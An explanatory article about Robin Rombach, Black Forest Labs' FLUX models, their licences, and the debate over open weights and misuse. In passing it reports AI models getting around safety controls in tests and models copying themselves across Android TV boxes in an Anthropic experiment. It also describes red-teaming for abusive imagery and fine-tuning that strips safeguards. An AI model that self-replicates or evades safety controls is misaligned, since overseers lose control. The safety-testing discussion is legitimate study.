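# Robin Rombach on open models, misuse and the mission of Black Forest Labs

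## Rombach, his company and its stated mission

Robin Rombach is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Black Forest Labs, which builds AI models for making and editing images and, more recently, video. The company has offices in Freiburg, Germany, and San Francisco. Rombach co-invented latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, which in 2022 let people turn a line of text into a picture on an ordinary gaming computer. He is also one of the best-known advocates of letting anyone download such models, and he argued for this to heads of government at the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026.

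### From physics to Freiburg

Rombach studied physics at Heidelberg University from 2013 to 2020. On stage at a Helsinki start-up conference, in Slush's *AI of the Hurricane* (2025), he said he began his degree convinced that he would never need to learn programming. He changed his mind when he had to write code that solved differential equations to simulate physical systems, and he liked how the solutions looked on the screen. Neural networks that generate pictures felt to him like the natural next step. He started a doctorate in Heidelberg's computer vision group, where he met some of his later co-founders, and moved with the group to LMU Munich in 2021. NEXT Conference's *Robin Rombach*, a speaker's biography, credits him with a key role in VQGAN, a network that compresses an image into a compact code. The work that made his name is also based on compression.

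A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, so it can make a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. Doing this for every pixel is slow and takes a lot of computing power. Latent diffusion first compresses pictures into a much smaller set of numbers, removes the noise from those, and then converts the result back into pixels. Rombach said the models could then run on "potato GPUs", meaning weak graphics chips, which were all his university had. He still thinks the shortage helped, and told the Slush audience that a lack of resources "forces innovation".

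Rombach and his colleagues then built Stable Diffusion with Stability AI, a British company. He describes this as a collaboration, while *From The Forest to The Stratosphere*, a profile by Germany's foreign trade and investment agency, GTAI, places the work after he and Andreas Blattmann had joined the company. He did join, bringing part of the Munich team with him, and was a research director there according to London Tech Week's *Robin Rombach*.

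In 2024 he founded Black Forest Labs with Blattmann, a mechanical engineer by training and a co-inventor of latent diffusion, and Patrick Esser, another of the Stable Diffusion researchers. GTAI counts ten founders in all. In August 2024 the company released its first models, the FLUX.1 family, and announced $31 million in seed funding led by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian venture capital firm. Sacra's *Black Forest Labs*, an investor research report, also lists General Catalyst and several individuals among the investors, including Timo Aila of the chip maker Nvidia.

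In December 2025, Salesforce Ventures and a firm named AMP led a $300 million round that valued Black Forest Labs at $3.25 billion. "More investors wanted to get involved than we could handle", Rombach told the business newspaper Handelsblatt, as quoted in GTAI's *German Start-Up Joins AI Elite*. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation with FLUX 3* (2026) puts the total raised at more than $450 million. The two public rounds come to about $330 million, so the company must have raised well over $100 million in between. That fits GTAI's account of an interim financing that the company deliberately kept private. Most of the investors in these accounts are American, which is relevant to what Rombach says about European independence.

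The company is small for that much money. GTAI's profile lists 70 employees, Rombach put the number at 90 in June 2026, and by October it was 100. Much of the company's reach comes through other firms' software and marketing. Adobe has put FLUX into Photoshop, Deutsche Telekom uses it in campaigns, and the stock-media platform Envato has made more than 51 million images with it, roughly a quarter of Envato's image-generation volume.

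### What "open" can mean

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine the model's output. Most disputes over openness are about who holds the weights and what the holders may do with them.

A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests and get pictures back. The provider sees each request and can refuse some, filter the results and close accounts. If the company publishes the weights instead, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without going through the company. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. A retailer might do this so that the model draws its shoes correctly, but the same method can be used to remove a safeguard.

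Open weights, in this sense, can come under any licence. A publisher may release the weights under a non-commercial licence, which lets hobbyists and researchers use them for free but requires businesses to pay or ask permission. Open source is stricter. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose, and some definitions also require the developer to disclose training code and information about the data. Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, grants those permissions but does not require the disclosure.

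Black Forest Labs offered versions of FLUX.1 under different terms. Rombach explained at Slush that the company kept the best model, FLUX.1 [pro], proprietary. It published the weights of [dev] under what he called an open-weight licence, and released [schnell] (German for "fast") under Apache. In *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), the announcement of its newest model on 3 December, the company also offers to license the weights to businesses, which can fine-tune them and run them on their own machines. This is easy to confuse with openness, but the weights go only to customers, not to the public.

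People in this debate, including Rombach, use these terms loosely. GTAI calls Stable Diffusion open source, and at Slush Rombach said the same of the models he had released over the years, though a few minutes later he distinguished the FLUX.1 licences fairly carefully. *德國AI新創籲歐洲樂觀迎發展 開放模型兼顧安全與創新* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of one of his interviews, explains open-weight models as ones whose code and data are partly available for download, which leaves out the weights. Rombach spoke to the G7 leaders of "open innovation", "open technology" and "open models", but used neither "open source" nor "open weights". He may only have been tactful towards listeners who had no use for licensing terms, but he used "open" both for models that are free for every purpose and for models that businesses have to pay for.

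### From image models to world models

The earliest dated statement of the company's mission comes from its backers. In *Investing in Black Forest Labs*, the a16z announcement of 1 August, Midha, Mascorro and colleagues (2024) described a team on a mission to build "the world's best open visual models for developers". They wrote that Black Forest Labs would build the underlying models, the "first mile", and leave the finished products, the "last mile", to others, and that it would earn money from a paid API and custom work for large firms while releasing core models under permissive licences. Rombach's biography for the NEXT Conference similarly describes his mission as advancing generative models for images and video and making them accessible to a broad audience.

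The company's models by then matched the description. FLUX.1 turns text into images. It became widely known when the chatbot Grok, on the social network X, began using it, and some of the resulting pictures caused controversy. FLUX.1 Kontext, which followed, edits an existing picture according to written instructions while keeping a character recognisable from one version to the next. Its open-weight version has 12 billion parameters and runs on consumer hardware. FLUX.2 can work from several reference images at once.

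By the end of 2025, Black Forest Labs was being described in terms of "visual intelligence". European Cloud gives the title of the company's December funding release as *Black Forest Labs Announces Series B Investment to Accelerate Frontier Visual Intelligence*, and *Black Forest Labs*, a page by its investor Notion Capital, calls it "the frontier AI research lab for visual intelligence". Neither description uses the word "open", although the earlier mission sentence had included openness. Notion Capital also lists "forward-thinking enterprises" alongside creators and developers as intended users of the technology. A headline and an investor's page are limited evidence of a change in mission, especially since the company continued to publish weights. Rombach also didn't mention openness when he told the magazine fDi Intelligence, in a remark quoted by GTAI, that the goal was "to produce the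 best AI tech in the world."

"Visual intelligence" had no settled definition either. At Slush, days before the funding news, Rombach distinguished two kinds of system. One is a text-to-image model that interprets a prompt well enough to put a meme's caption and line break in the right place. He called this "intelligent rendering" and seems to have used "visual intelligence" for it too, adding that it only involves generation. The other is a more general model that can understand images and video as well as generate them. The company later used "visual intelligence" to cover both.

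The same conversation turned to world models, which learn to represent a physical scene and predict how it will change, so that a user or a robot can act inside it. Thomas Wolf, co-founder of Hugging Face, the platform where most developers publish and download open models, said there were almost no open-source world models. Rombach agreed that the field was exciting but said the models would still need to render in real time and remember minutes of video. He thought feeding every past frame back into the network would work up to a point, then hit limits even with a great many chips. He also wanted models "two orders of magnitude faster".

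Seven months later, the company had adopted this research interest as its description of itself. In a speech that Black Forest Labs published as *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), Rombach told the summit, "We develop 'world models'." He argued that language is a compressed and limited representation of the world, that models which learn from "thousands of years of video" can capture what language leaves out, and that the technology will transform every part of the economy. He concluded that visual models, alongside language models, would soon be "critical economic infrastructure". His claim about the limits of language is plausible, but he offered no evidence for the forecast about infrastructure. His case for openness depends heavily on that forecast, because it rests on the danger of leaving infrastructure to a handful of firms.

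FLUX 3 followed on 23 July 2026, five weeks after the company posted the speech. The press release, *Black Forest Labs Unveils FLUX 3, A New Multimodal Frontier Model* (2026), returned to the phrase "visual intelligence" and described a single architecture that learns jointly from images, video, audio and action prediction (working out what movements a robot should make). Hugging Face's *FLUX 3 Model Overview* puts the training data at tens of millions of hours of general video, plus hundreds of thousands of hours of video of objects being manipulated. Ten million hours is about 1,140 years, so Rombach's "thousands of years" was a fair description of the running time. The company released FLUX 3 first to early-access customers, through the API and private weights, and promised an open-weight version later.

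The training method, Self-Flow, is part of how one model can take in so many kinds of data. Image generators have often relied on a separate network, such as the image encoder DINOv2, to help them learn what is in a picture. According to daily.dev, which summarises a talk by the company's Stephen Batifol, Self-Flow does without this network, and the model learns to represent its data and to generate it in the same process. A network trained only on pictures is presumably little use for sound or a robot arm's movements.

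Black Forest Labs is betting that a network that learns to predict what happens next in a video also learns something about how objects behave, and that a robot can use that knowledge. In *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the company writes that images supply spatial detail, video adds motion and physical dynamics, and audio carries information about events and interactions. FLUX 3 Action, from September 2026, tests the idea by predicting future video and robot movements together. Move the Needle reported that on 23 October the model ranked second on RoboLab-120, Nvidia's leaderboard for simulated manipulation tasks, although it succeeded only 42.9% of the time.

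There is less evidence from real factories. FLUX-mimic, a separate collaboration, derives robot actions from features of the visual model, and the company says that the carmaker Audi has tested and deployed it. 葉 mentions only tests on production-line tasks. Neither account includes a success rate or the number of robots, so it is only safe to say that the system has been tested at Audi.

The company is still some way from overcoming the obstacles Rombach listed. FLUX 3 makes clips of up to 20 seconds, while he had spoken of models that remember minutes. FLUX 3.1 Image takes three seconds to make a one-megapixel picture, but a scene that someone can walk through needs at least twenty frames per second. The comparison is rough, since a video model does not draw each frame from scratch, but it suggests why he asked for an improvement of two orders of magnitude. The company's research is heading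 towards world models, but its newest product is an image model for online shops, film studios and other customers who want pictures in bulk.

### The record of his statements

The G7 speech is the only full text. It was prepared in advance and published on the company's own website, and in it Rombach, the chief executive, asks governments not to discourage open models, which help his company find customers. At Slush he had called the open FLUX models a "really good top of funnel" for the paid one, but he left that out in Evian. This doesn't make the speech insincere, but its figures and comparisons need outside support.

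The transcript of the November 2025 Slush conversation is almost complete, and it is the better source for how Rombach thinks when he speaks unscripted. However, it is machine-generated and labels some of Rombach's answers as Wolf's and vice versa, so readers can tell who is speaking only from the content.

His first long interview after the launch was a podcast of 16 August 2024, together with Blattmann and Esser. According to the summary in a16z's *The Researcher to Founder Journey, and the Power of Open Models* (2024), the founders explain the benefits of open models and of sharing research. The host, Anjney Midha, was unlikely to ask hard questions. He had co-signed a16z's investment announcement two weeks earlier, and his own firm, AMP, would later co-lead the $300 million round. The organisers' page for Rombach's appearance at London Tech Week on 8 June 2026 gives his biography and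 the session title, "The Emerging Case for Sovereign AI Development in Europe", but not his position.

The rest are press extracts. GTAI took its quotations from Handelsblatt and fDi Intelligence, and many of them praise Freiburg, unsurprisingly for an agency whose job is to attract business to Germany. The news agency AFP interviewed Rombach in September 2026, and newspapers published different versions of the piece. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Startup Urges Optimism from Europe despite Safety Fears* (2026) prints his remark that "the main thing that can wipe out humanity is stupidity" as a photo caption. 葉, working from the Kuwait Times version, links the same remark to human error. Neither includes the question that prompted it.

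## Why he wants models released openly, and what the company releases

Rombach made most of his case for open models in a few sentences at the G7 summit in June 2026. In the text that Black Forest Labs published, he argued that sharing technology openly lets businesses build their own AI systems "rather than renting them from a handful of companies". He called open technology "vital for transparency, competition, and strategic independence in AI". He also argued that a "culture of open innovation made AI possible in the first place", citing the 2017 transformer paper, in which Google researchers described the network design behind today's language models.

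He added to this in his AFP interview in September 2026, when some industry leaders wanted to slow AI development because models had got around safety controls in tests. In 葉's paraphrase, Rombach said that open weights make AI more transparent and safer, and that it is fundamentally wrong for a few companies to control a key technology, which would then be hard to supervise. Asharq Al-Awsat quotes him in English as saying that Europe's mindset should shift towards optimism and opportunity, "and not to one of risk and fear".

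Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. They might be grateful for the transformer paper and still think nobody should publish the weights of a model that can help design a virus.

### What the history supports

Rombach's historical claim is the easiest to accept, but it is a better reason to publish research than to publish weights, which he also needs to justify. The transformer paper made a method public, and other companies used it to build models whose weights they have never released.

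His own career is better evidence. He told the summit that his team, while at German universities, had "pioneered and published many of the techniques" behind visual generative AI. With Stable Diffusion, the public got the weights as well as the research. He also said the team had co-developed three of the five most popular open generative models of all time, but he did not say who ranked them or how they measured popularity.

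The company has been less forthcoming about at least one of its recent models. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* (2026), an entry in a Dutch-funded database on how open AI models are, covers FLUX.2 [dev]. It reports a blog post but no preprint or peer-reviewed paper, and no training code, list of data sources or information about the hardware. The company did publish a technical paper in 2025 on FLUX.1 Kontext, its editing model. But FLUX.2 [dev] is close to the reverse of Rombach's example, in which Google published and explained the transformer's design. A researcher who downloads FLUX.2 [dev] can run it and study its structure but cannot find out how the company trained it.

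### What outsiders can inspect

Rombach did not explain in Evian what he meant by "transparency". The obvious meaning is that people outside the company can examine the model, which is easier when they can download the weights. A tester who has the weights can try any number of prompts without the developer watching or closing the account. The tester can also look at the network's internal activity, fine-tune the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and repeat the test a year later on the same version. A provider that sells access through an API can change the model or its filters between tests, and the tester may never know.

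Public bodies do carry out tests of this sort. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre are examining Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European systems. But a public authority can often get access to a closed model too, either by asking or by using legal powers. Open weights probably matter more to a doctoral student or a journalist, because a company has less reason to give them access.

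The weights reveal much less about the data a model was trained on. A researcher can sometimes get an image model to reproduce a picture it memorised, which is strong evidence that the picture was in the training data, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the picture was absent. A photographer who wants to know whether FLUX.2 [dev] learned from her work therefore has no reliable way to find out, and neither does anyone checking whether the data included illegal images. At a Paris technology fair in 2025, Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, said the biggest remaining challenge was the origin of data and the rights to it. FLUX.2 [dev] falls far short of the models a fellow panellist hoped for, which the Initiative's *Open Source and the future of European AI sovereignty* describes as "not just open-weight, but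 fully transparent, reproducible, and collectively owned".

Inspection also improves safety only if someone fixes the flaws it finds. When volunteers repair a flaw in ordinary open-source software, most users want the repair and install it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but a person who liked the flaw can keep using the old one. So Rombach's claim that open weights increase safety is most convincing for faults that users want fixed, and least convincing for deliberate misuse.

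### "By definition, there's more risk"

Guillaume Princen, head of international business at Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, took the opposite view in Dublin on 14 October 2026. He told Bloomberg TV that he could not speak for open models, but that "by definition, there's more risk with them." Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*, points out that Princen is the company's top sales executive outside the United States, and that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Eight days before Princen spoke, Anthropic's French competitor Mistral had launched a large model and promised to release its weights. Both Princen and Rombach have a commercial reason for their positions on openness.

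His claim is nearly right if we compare two ways of releasing the same model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up the controls that an API provides, which gives people who want to misuse the model more options without removing any. Rombach conceded much of this to the G7 leaders when he said that "it can be difficult to withdraw these models once they're released".

But the definition does not determine how an open model compares with a different, closed one. A small open image generator will not write malware, while a closed language model might. The claim also covers only some of the risks. It leaves out flaws that independent researchers find sooner because they have the weights, and any harm from a few firms controlling the technology.

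Constantin also cites two pieces of evidence for the worry. SaferAI, a safety organisation, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, whereas Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the benchmark. This striking gap may be due to how the two developers trained their models, not how they released them. An open developer can train a model to refuse, although users can later fine-tune the refusals away. In the other experiment, Anthropic researchers got small models to copy themselves across cheap Android TV boxes. All the models were open, so the experiment had no closed model for comparison. It still illustrates a risk of open weights, because a program can only copy a model whose weights it can reach.

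Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had taken a narrower position in July. By Constantin's account, he wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. On this view, whether a model should be open depends on what it can do. Rombach could accept that for FLUX if "dangerous capabilities" means help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. He would find it harder to accept if the phrase also covers sexual deepfakes, which he lists among the problems of open visual models.

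Princen and Amodei both respond to the claim that open weights are safe. Neither shows that businesses are better off renting models, or that open publication did not help create the field. If the risks were great enough, they could outweigh the benefits of openness to businesses and the field, but those benefits would still exist.

### Independence and the handful of firms

Rombach's claim about strategic independence is partly true. A company that has a copy of a model can keep running it if a foreign supplier raises its prices or shuts its API, but it still depends on the developer for the next version. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns in *Towards European open digital ecosystems* that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Cyron and Jitsev go further in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our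 own open frontier models*, arguing that only those who can develop general-purpose frontier models have technological sovereignty, and that building specialised ones is not enough. Their point about specialised models is awkward for Black Forest Labs, which is best known for image generation, and may be one reason why the shift to world models matters to its political case.

Rombach objects to control by a few companies on moral principle, so evidence about risk cannot refute his objection. He would presumably object even if those companies behaved well. Evidence can, however, show whether open releases loosen their control. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) summarises a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long supported open software. The report found that open models were gaining ground on cost, capability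 and adoption.

However, companies that publish weights often withhold their best models. In October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, observes that the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act rewards this split. Customers who want the most capable model still have to go to the few firms that own one. Black Forest Labs has divided its models in much the same way since its first release.

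### What the company has released

A business can build with some FLUX models itself, but can only pay for access to others. The table covers the main image models up to December 2026.

| Model | Date | Availability | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | August 2024 | Public download | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | August 2024 | Public download | Non-commercial; businesses pay |
| FLUX.1 [pro] | August 2024 | API, no public weights | Commercial use of images included in the price |
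| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | Gated download on Hugging Face | Non-commercial; businesses pay |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | By June 2026 | Public download | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | By June 2026 | Public download | Non-commercial; businesses pay |
| FLUX 3 Image | Family unveiled July 2026 | Hosted by the company; weights for business customers | Commercial agreement |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | 15 October 2026 | Public download and API | FLUX Kommunity License |
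| FLUX 3.1 Image | 3 December 2026 | API; weights for business customers | API terms or commercial agreement |

FLUX.2 [klein], named after the German word for "small", comes in two sizes, 4B and 9B, with four and nine billion parameters. The company gives away full commercial rights to the 4B model and charges businesses for the 9B model.

The non-commercial licences are not open source. The European Open Source AI Index notes that the Open Source Initiative has not approved the FLUX.2 [dev] licence, and ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, classifies Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* as "Proprietary Free". The company's code repository lists the same terms for several models related to FLUX.1 [dev], including the Kontext editing model. Black Forest Labs released the autoencoder, the part that compresses pictures and turns the result back into pixels,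 under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

Klein appears to be the only FLUX 3 model whose weights the public can download, and no model in the family appears to have an Apache 2.0 licence. Businesses that want to run the full-size image model themselves have to ask Black Forest Labs, whose product page, *FLUX 3 Image*, has a link to "Talk to us about commercial weights". So the company has kept its July promise of an open-weight version, at least for images, but with a smaller model.

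In internal tests that Black Forest Labs reported in October, that smaller model, FLUX 3 Image Klein, scored above FLUX.2 [pro], a closed model of the previous generation. In making images from text, it also scored 91 Elo points above FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, which means winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. If these results are roughly right, the public can now download a better model than the one customers recently had to use through the API. This is a point in Rombach's favour, because the free models keep improving even though they are behind the paid ones.

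### What a small firm may do for free

Suppose a firm with three employees wants to sell an online service that redecorates photographs of people's living rooms. It expects to make 20,000 images a month.

The firm can build the service on FLUX.2 [klein] 4B without paying Black Forest Labs anything. According to Black Forest Labs' model card, *FLUX.2 klein 4B*, the model needs about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a good gaming computer has. The firm may fine-tune the model on pictures of its own sofas and charge customers for the service. If it passes the model on, it has to include the Apache licence and the existing notices. It could do the same with FLUX.1 [schnell].

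The larger FLUX.2 [klein] 9B might give better pictures, and the firm can download it just as easily. But Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* makes the weights free only for "non-commercial and non-production use". The firm can't put the model into a paid service under those terms, though trying it on an office computer seems to be allowed. Black Forest Labs' help page *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* (2026) confirms that commercial use of the 9B model requires a paid licence.

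The same restriction applies to the [dev] models, for which the company publishes a standard price. Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* lists $999 a month for up to 100,000 images and one cent for each image after that. At 20,000 images a month, the firm would pay about five cents each, and it would also need its own hardware. It would have to report how many images it makes, or install tracking software if asked. If the licence ends, Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require the firm to delete the model and everything derived from it, which presumably includes the version trained on its sofas.

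FLUX 3 Image Klein is newer and runs on graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. The October announcement names the FLUX Kommunity License but does not include its terms. The announcement invites teams to "evaluate and adapt the model on their own infrastructure", but that is not permission to sell a service, so the firm should read the licence before it charges anyone.

The firm could instead use the API, where the price of each image includes commercial rights. At $0.009 per image, the starting price for FLUX 3 Image Klein, 20,000 images would cost $180 a month. FLUX 3.1 Image, at the prices Black Forest Labs announced in December, would cost $300 in its fast mode or $600 in its higher-quality mode. All of these are cheaper than the [dev] licence. The licence becomes cheaper than the fast mode of FLUX 3.1 only above about 66,600 images a month. It never becomes cheaper than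 FLUX 3 Image Klein, which costs $900 for 100,000 images and less than the licence for each further image. These are different models and the comparison leaves out quality, but a small firm has little financial reason to buy the licence. It might still buy one to keep customers' photographs on its own machines, or to fine-tune the model.

Rombach's claim that openness frees businesses from renting is therefore true for this firm if the 4B model is good enough or the Kommunity terms turn out generous. Otherwise, the firm will be renting from Black Forest Labs.

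### How free weights bring in paying customers

People who download FLUX cost the company very little, because they pay for their own computers and electricity. Some of them write tools and tutorials, which make the model easier for others to adopt. On the day FLUX 3 Image Klein came out, it worked in ComfyUI and Diffusers, two popular programs for running image models, and hobbyists could train LoRAs for it, the small add-on files that teach a model a new style or subject. Black Forest Labs can offer a licence or an API to users who want to sell something or need a better model than the free one. This is what Rombach meant at Slush by the "top of funnel".

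The non-commercial licence on [dev] lets Black Forest Labs charge companies for commercial use. Under Apache 2.0, any hosting company could sell access to the model and pay nothing.

It is hard to tell how much money the company makes this way. Sacra estimates its annualised revenue at $96 million in August 2025. About 8,000 businesses would need the $999 licence to produce that much, so large contracts probably matter more. Sacra reports contracts worth roughly $300 million in total, with customers including Meta, Adobe, Canva and Snap. Meta's contract, signed in September 2025, is worth $140 million over several years, almost half the total. Meta is the kind of technology giant Rombach does not want businesses to depend on. Free downloads may have helped win these customers by making FLUX well known, but the public evidence for that is mostly Rombach's own remark.

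None of this refutes his argument. Whatever the company hopes to gain, a licence can still let firms build freely, and testers can still find flaws in published weights. But commercial success doesn't show that open release benefits anyone besides the company and its users.

The commercial motive is a fairly good guide to what the company will publish. A firm with this business model can be expected to give away enough to attract developers and hold back what large customers will pay for, and the releases so far fit this pattern. If a free model began to take customers from the paid ones, Rombach's principles would still favour publishing the next one, but his investors might disagree.

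## How he weighs misuse, and what the company does about it

Rombach told the G7 leaders that open models "can be misused or modified to produce unlawful and deeply harmful content", especially in image, video and audio, and that copies are hard to withdraw after release. But in the text Black Forest Labs published, he said the company wanted to show that visual AI "can be both open and responsible, not one or the other", which he called partly a technical challenge. As a sign of progress, he said that when testers tried to get sexual deepfakes or child abuse material, the company's latest open models had "over 10 times fewer vulnerabilities" than those from Big Tech. He weighed the risk of misuse against the danger that a "climate of fear" would leave the world dependent on a few companies.

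The word "modified" is a problem for this argument. The tenfold figure covers people who ask a finished model for an abusive picture, but not people who first retrain the model to remove its resistance to such requests. They need the weights to do that on their own computers without the developer knowing.

### The tenfold figure

The figure comes from red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model produce forbidden output. Black Forest Labs commissioned the tests from an outside firm, Cinder, and described them in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (February 2026). Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some with text alone and others with one or more pictures for the model to alter. Some asked for abusive images directly, while others disguised the request. Human labellers judged the results. For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which includes sexual deepfakes, they considered whether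 the picture showed someone undressed who was still identifiable. For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), they used criteria that the company says are consistent with legal definitions.

Cinder tested five FLUX.2 models, the large [dev] and four versions of the smaller [klein], and ran the same evaluation on other firms' open-weight models. Black Forest Labs reports that its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as the others. Cinder had also tested earlier versions, before the company finished training them to resist such requests. The extra training reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent. The [klein] models, which the company expects people to run most widely on their own machines, had the fewest vulnerabilities.

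This is good evidence that the company worked on safety before release and that the work changed the models, but much weaker evidence about how safe the models are. The company's chart gives each model's failure rate relative to that of the worst model tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so a reader cannot tell how often any of them produced an abusive picture.

A hypothetical example shows why that matters. Suppose a rival model gives in to 50% of abusive prompts and a FLUX model to 5%. Someone who tries 100 prompts on the FLUX model is almost certain to get at least one abusive picture. Now suppose the rates are 1% and 0.1%. The same 100 attempts on the FLUX model would have about a one in ten chance of producing anything. Black Forest Labs could truthfully announce a tenfold improvement in either case. (The sum treats each attempt as independent, and a person who learns from failed attempts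 would do better.)

The company also asked Cinder to test other open models as a comparison for estimating "marginal risk", the danger that a release adds to what is already available. If people can already download a model that is easier to misuse, releasing a more resistant one adds little danger from those who use models unmodified. But someone might choose FLUX because its pictures look better, then retrain it to remove the safeguards. The added danger then depends on how well FLUX resists that retraining.

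The comparison contains no closed models either, so it can't show that an open FLUX is as safe as one behind an API. The large technology firms that Black Forest Labs names are Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, all Chinese, but some of Rombach's listeners probably thought of Google or Meta when he said "Big Tech" in Evian.

### From training data to takedowns

Black Forest Labs says that no single measure will stop all misuse and that it relies on several. The first is filtering the training data to remove known CSAM and several categories of nude and pornographic pictures. The company removes lawful pornography as well because a model can combine what it learned from lawful pictures to produce an unlawful one.

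To combat CSAM, Black Forest Labs works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and gets it removed. The company joined in March 2025, almost eight months after it released FLUX.1. According to the charity's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025), membership gives the company access to a list of more than 2.7 million hashes. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a picture, and a developer can compare these hashes with those of its training images without anyone having to look at the abuse. The method finds only pictures that the charity has already catalogued, which is one reason to filter more broadly.

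In his own statement to the charity, Rombach described the company's mission as creating "the best generative media models and infrastructure" and said that a commitment to prevent misuse of the technology was "a fundamental part of this mission". He made this commitment more than a year before the G7 speech, so he did not come up with it for the politicians there. It is also broader than anything he said in Evian, where he spoke of fewer vulnerabilities but did not promise to prevent misuse.

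After the main training, the company fine-tunes each model several times to suppress certain concepts, so that it will not, for example, undress a person in an uploaded photograph. The effects of this training and of the data filtering are in the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets them.

Filters are separate programs that check prompts and pictures, and they protect people only if someone runs them. Black Forest Labs can apply several on its own servers, including some from Microsoft and Hive, a firm that sells content detection. It also includes filters in the download packages, but users can leave them out. The company says that standard moderation in deployment can eliminate "most, if not all" of the remaining vulnerabilities. That may well be true for a business that wants to keep abuse off its service, but a teenager making a fake nude of a classmate at home has no reason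 to turn the filter on.

The licences are meant to help with this, but the most permissive one does little. According to its model card for *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, Black Forest Labs requires users of the larger 9B models to filter outputs or review them by hand, but only encourages this for the 4B models, which it released under Apache 2.0. The company also lists forbidden uses in the card, including non-consensual intimate imagery and the exploitation of minors, but states that nothing in the card restricts the licence. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake with the 4B model may be committing a crime, but the list gives Black Forest Labs no licence term to enforce. Hugging Face counted about 229,000 downloads of this version in a month. In the company's favour, the models it released on these terms belong to the [klein] family, which did best in Cinder's tests.

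The company treats labelling similarly. Pictures from its API carry signed metadata that identifies them as AI-generated. For people who run the model themselves, the company includes an example watermark in the code, which they can delete.

After releasing a model, Black Forest Labs looks for abuse on its own services and among outside developers. It sends takedown requests and may ban users, though a ban cuts off access only to the API. It also has a reporting relationship with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

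### Retraining a model that resists

In its February report, Black Forest Labs acknowledged that Cinder's evaluation "could not directly measure" resistance to fine-tuning or to LoRA add-ons. The company expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models, because an attacker would need more skill, data and computing power. This is plausible, because a model trained on little pornography would need more training to produce it than a model that can already produce it and has only been trained to refuse.

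It is unclear how much harder it would be. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews research on defences meant to survive retraining. When outside testers attack them, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that held for thousands of steps. Much of this research concerns language models, so the numbers may not apply to FLUX, but they are a reason to test the company's expectation before relying on it.

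OpenAI has shown that such a test is possible. It fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models adversarially before release and published the results. No other developer whose documents the review examined reported doing this, and the review covered the makers of ten language and multimodal models chosen for their popularity as of October 2025. For FLUX, the review used the 2025 paper on the Kontext editing model and found one to three sentences on filtering data for safety and no mention of tests against tampering. Black Forest Labs may have done work it did not describe. Most other image and video developers in the review did not mention even data filtering, so the company was no more secretive than its peers. But Rombach asks governments to treat it as an example of responsible openness, and for that it needs to do better than its peers on the risk specific to open weights.

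Meanwhile, Black Forest Labs has made fine-tuning easier. In October 2026 it released FLUX 3 Image Klein with a base model it describes as "built for fine-tuning". It had already recommended the FLUX.2 base models for the same purpose. Cinder's February results are for FLUX.2, so they don't show how easily someone could retrain the newer model.

There is some evidence that the company still filters its data. Its public summary of FLUX 3's training data (Black Forest Labs, 2026) mentions "safety filtering" before training. *FLUX 3 Image Klein, malý cenzurovaný generativní model*, from the Czech technology site AbcLinuxu, calls the model "small" and "censored" in its title and describes the resulting censorship as unfortunate. Many people who dislike such filtering don't want to harm anyone, but they are a ready audience for add-ons that undo it, and anyone can use an add-on once it is public.

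Black Forest Labs would find it hard to stop offering fine-tuning, because customers pay for it. The company offers businesses its engineers' help in adapting the weights of FLUX 3.1 Image to their products or visual style. It knows who these customers are and has contracts with them, neither of which is true of people who download the base model anonymously.

### Deepfake add-ons for FLUX

People began using FLUX for deepfakes soon after its release. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, examined the names, descriptions and download counts of modified image models on Hugging Face and on Civitai, a site where hobbyists share such models, without generating any pictures. Of the 4,358 FLUX variants in the study, 1,271 (29%) were designed to depict identifiable people, compared with 7.3% of Stable Diffusion variants. About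 97% of the FLUX deepfake models depicted women.

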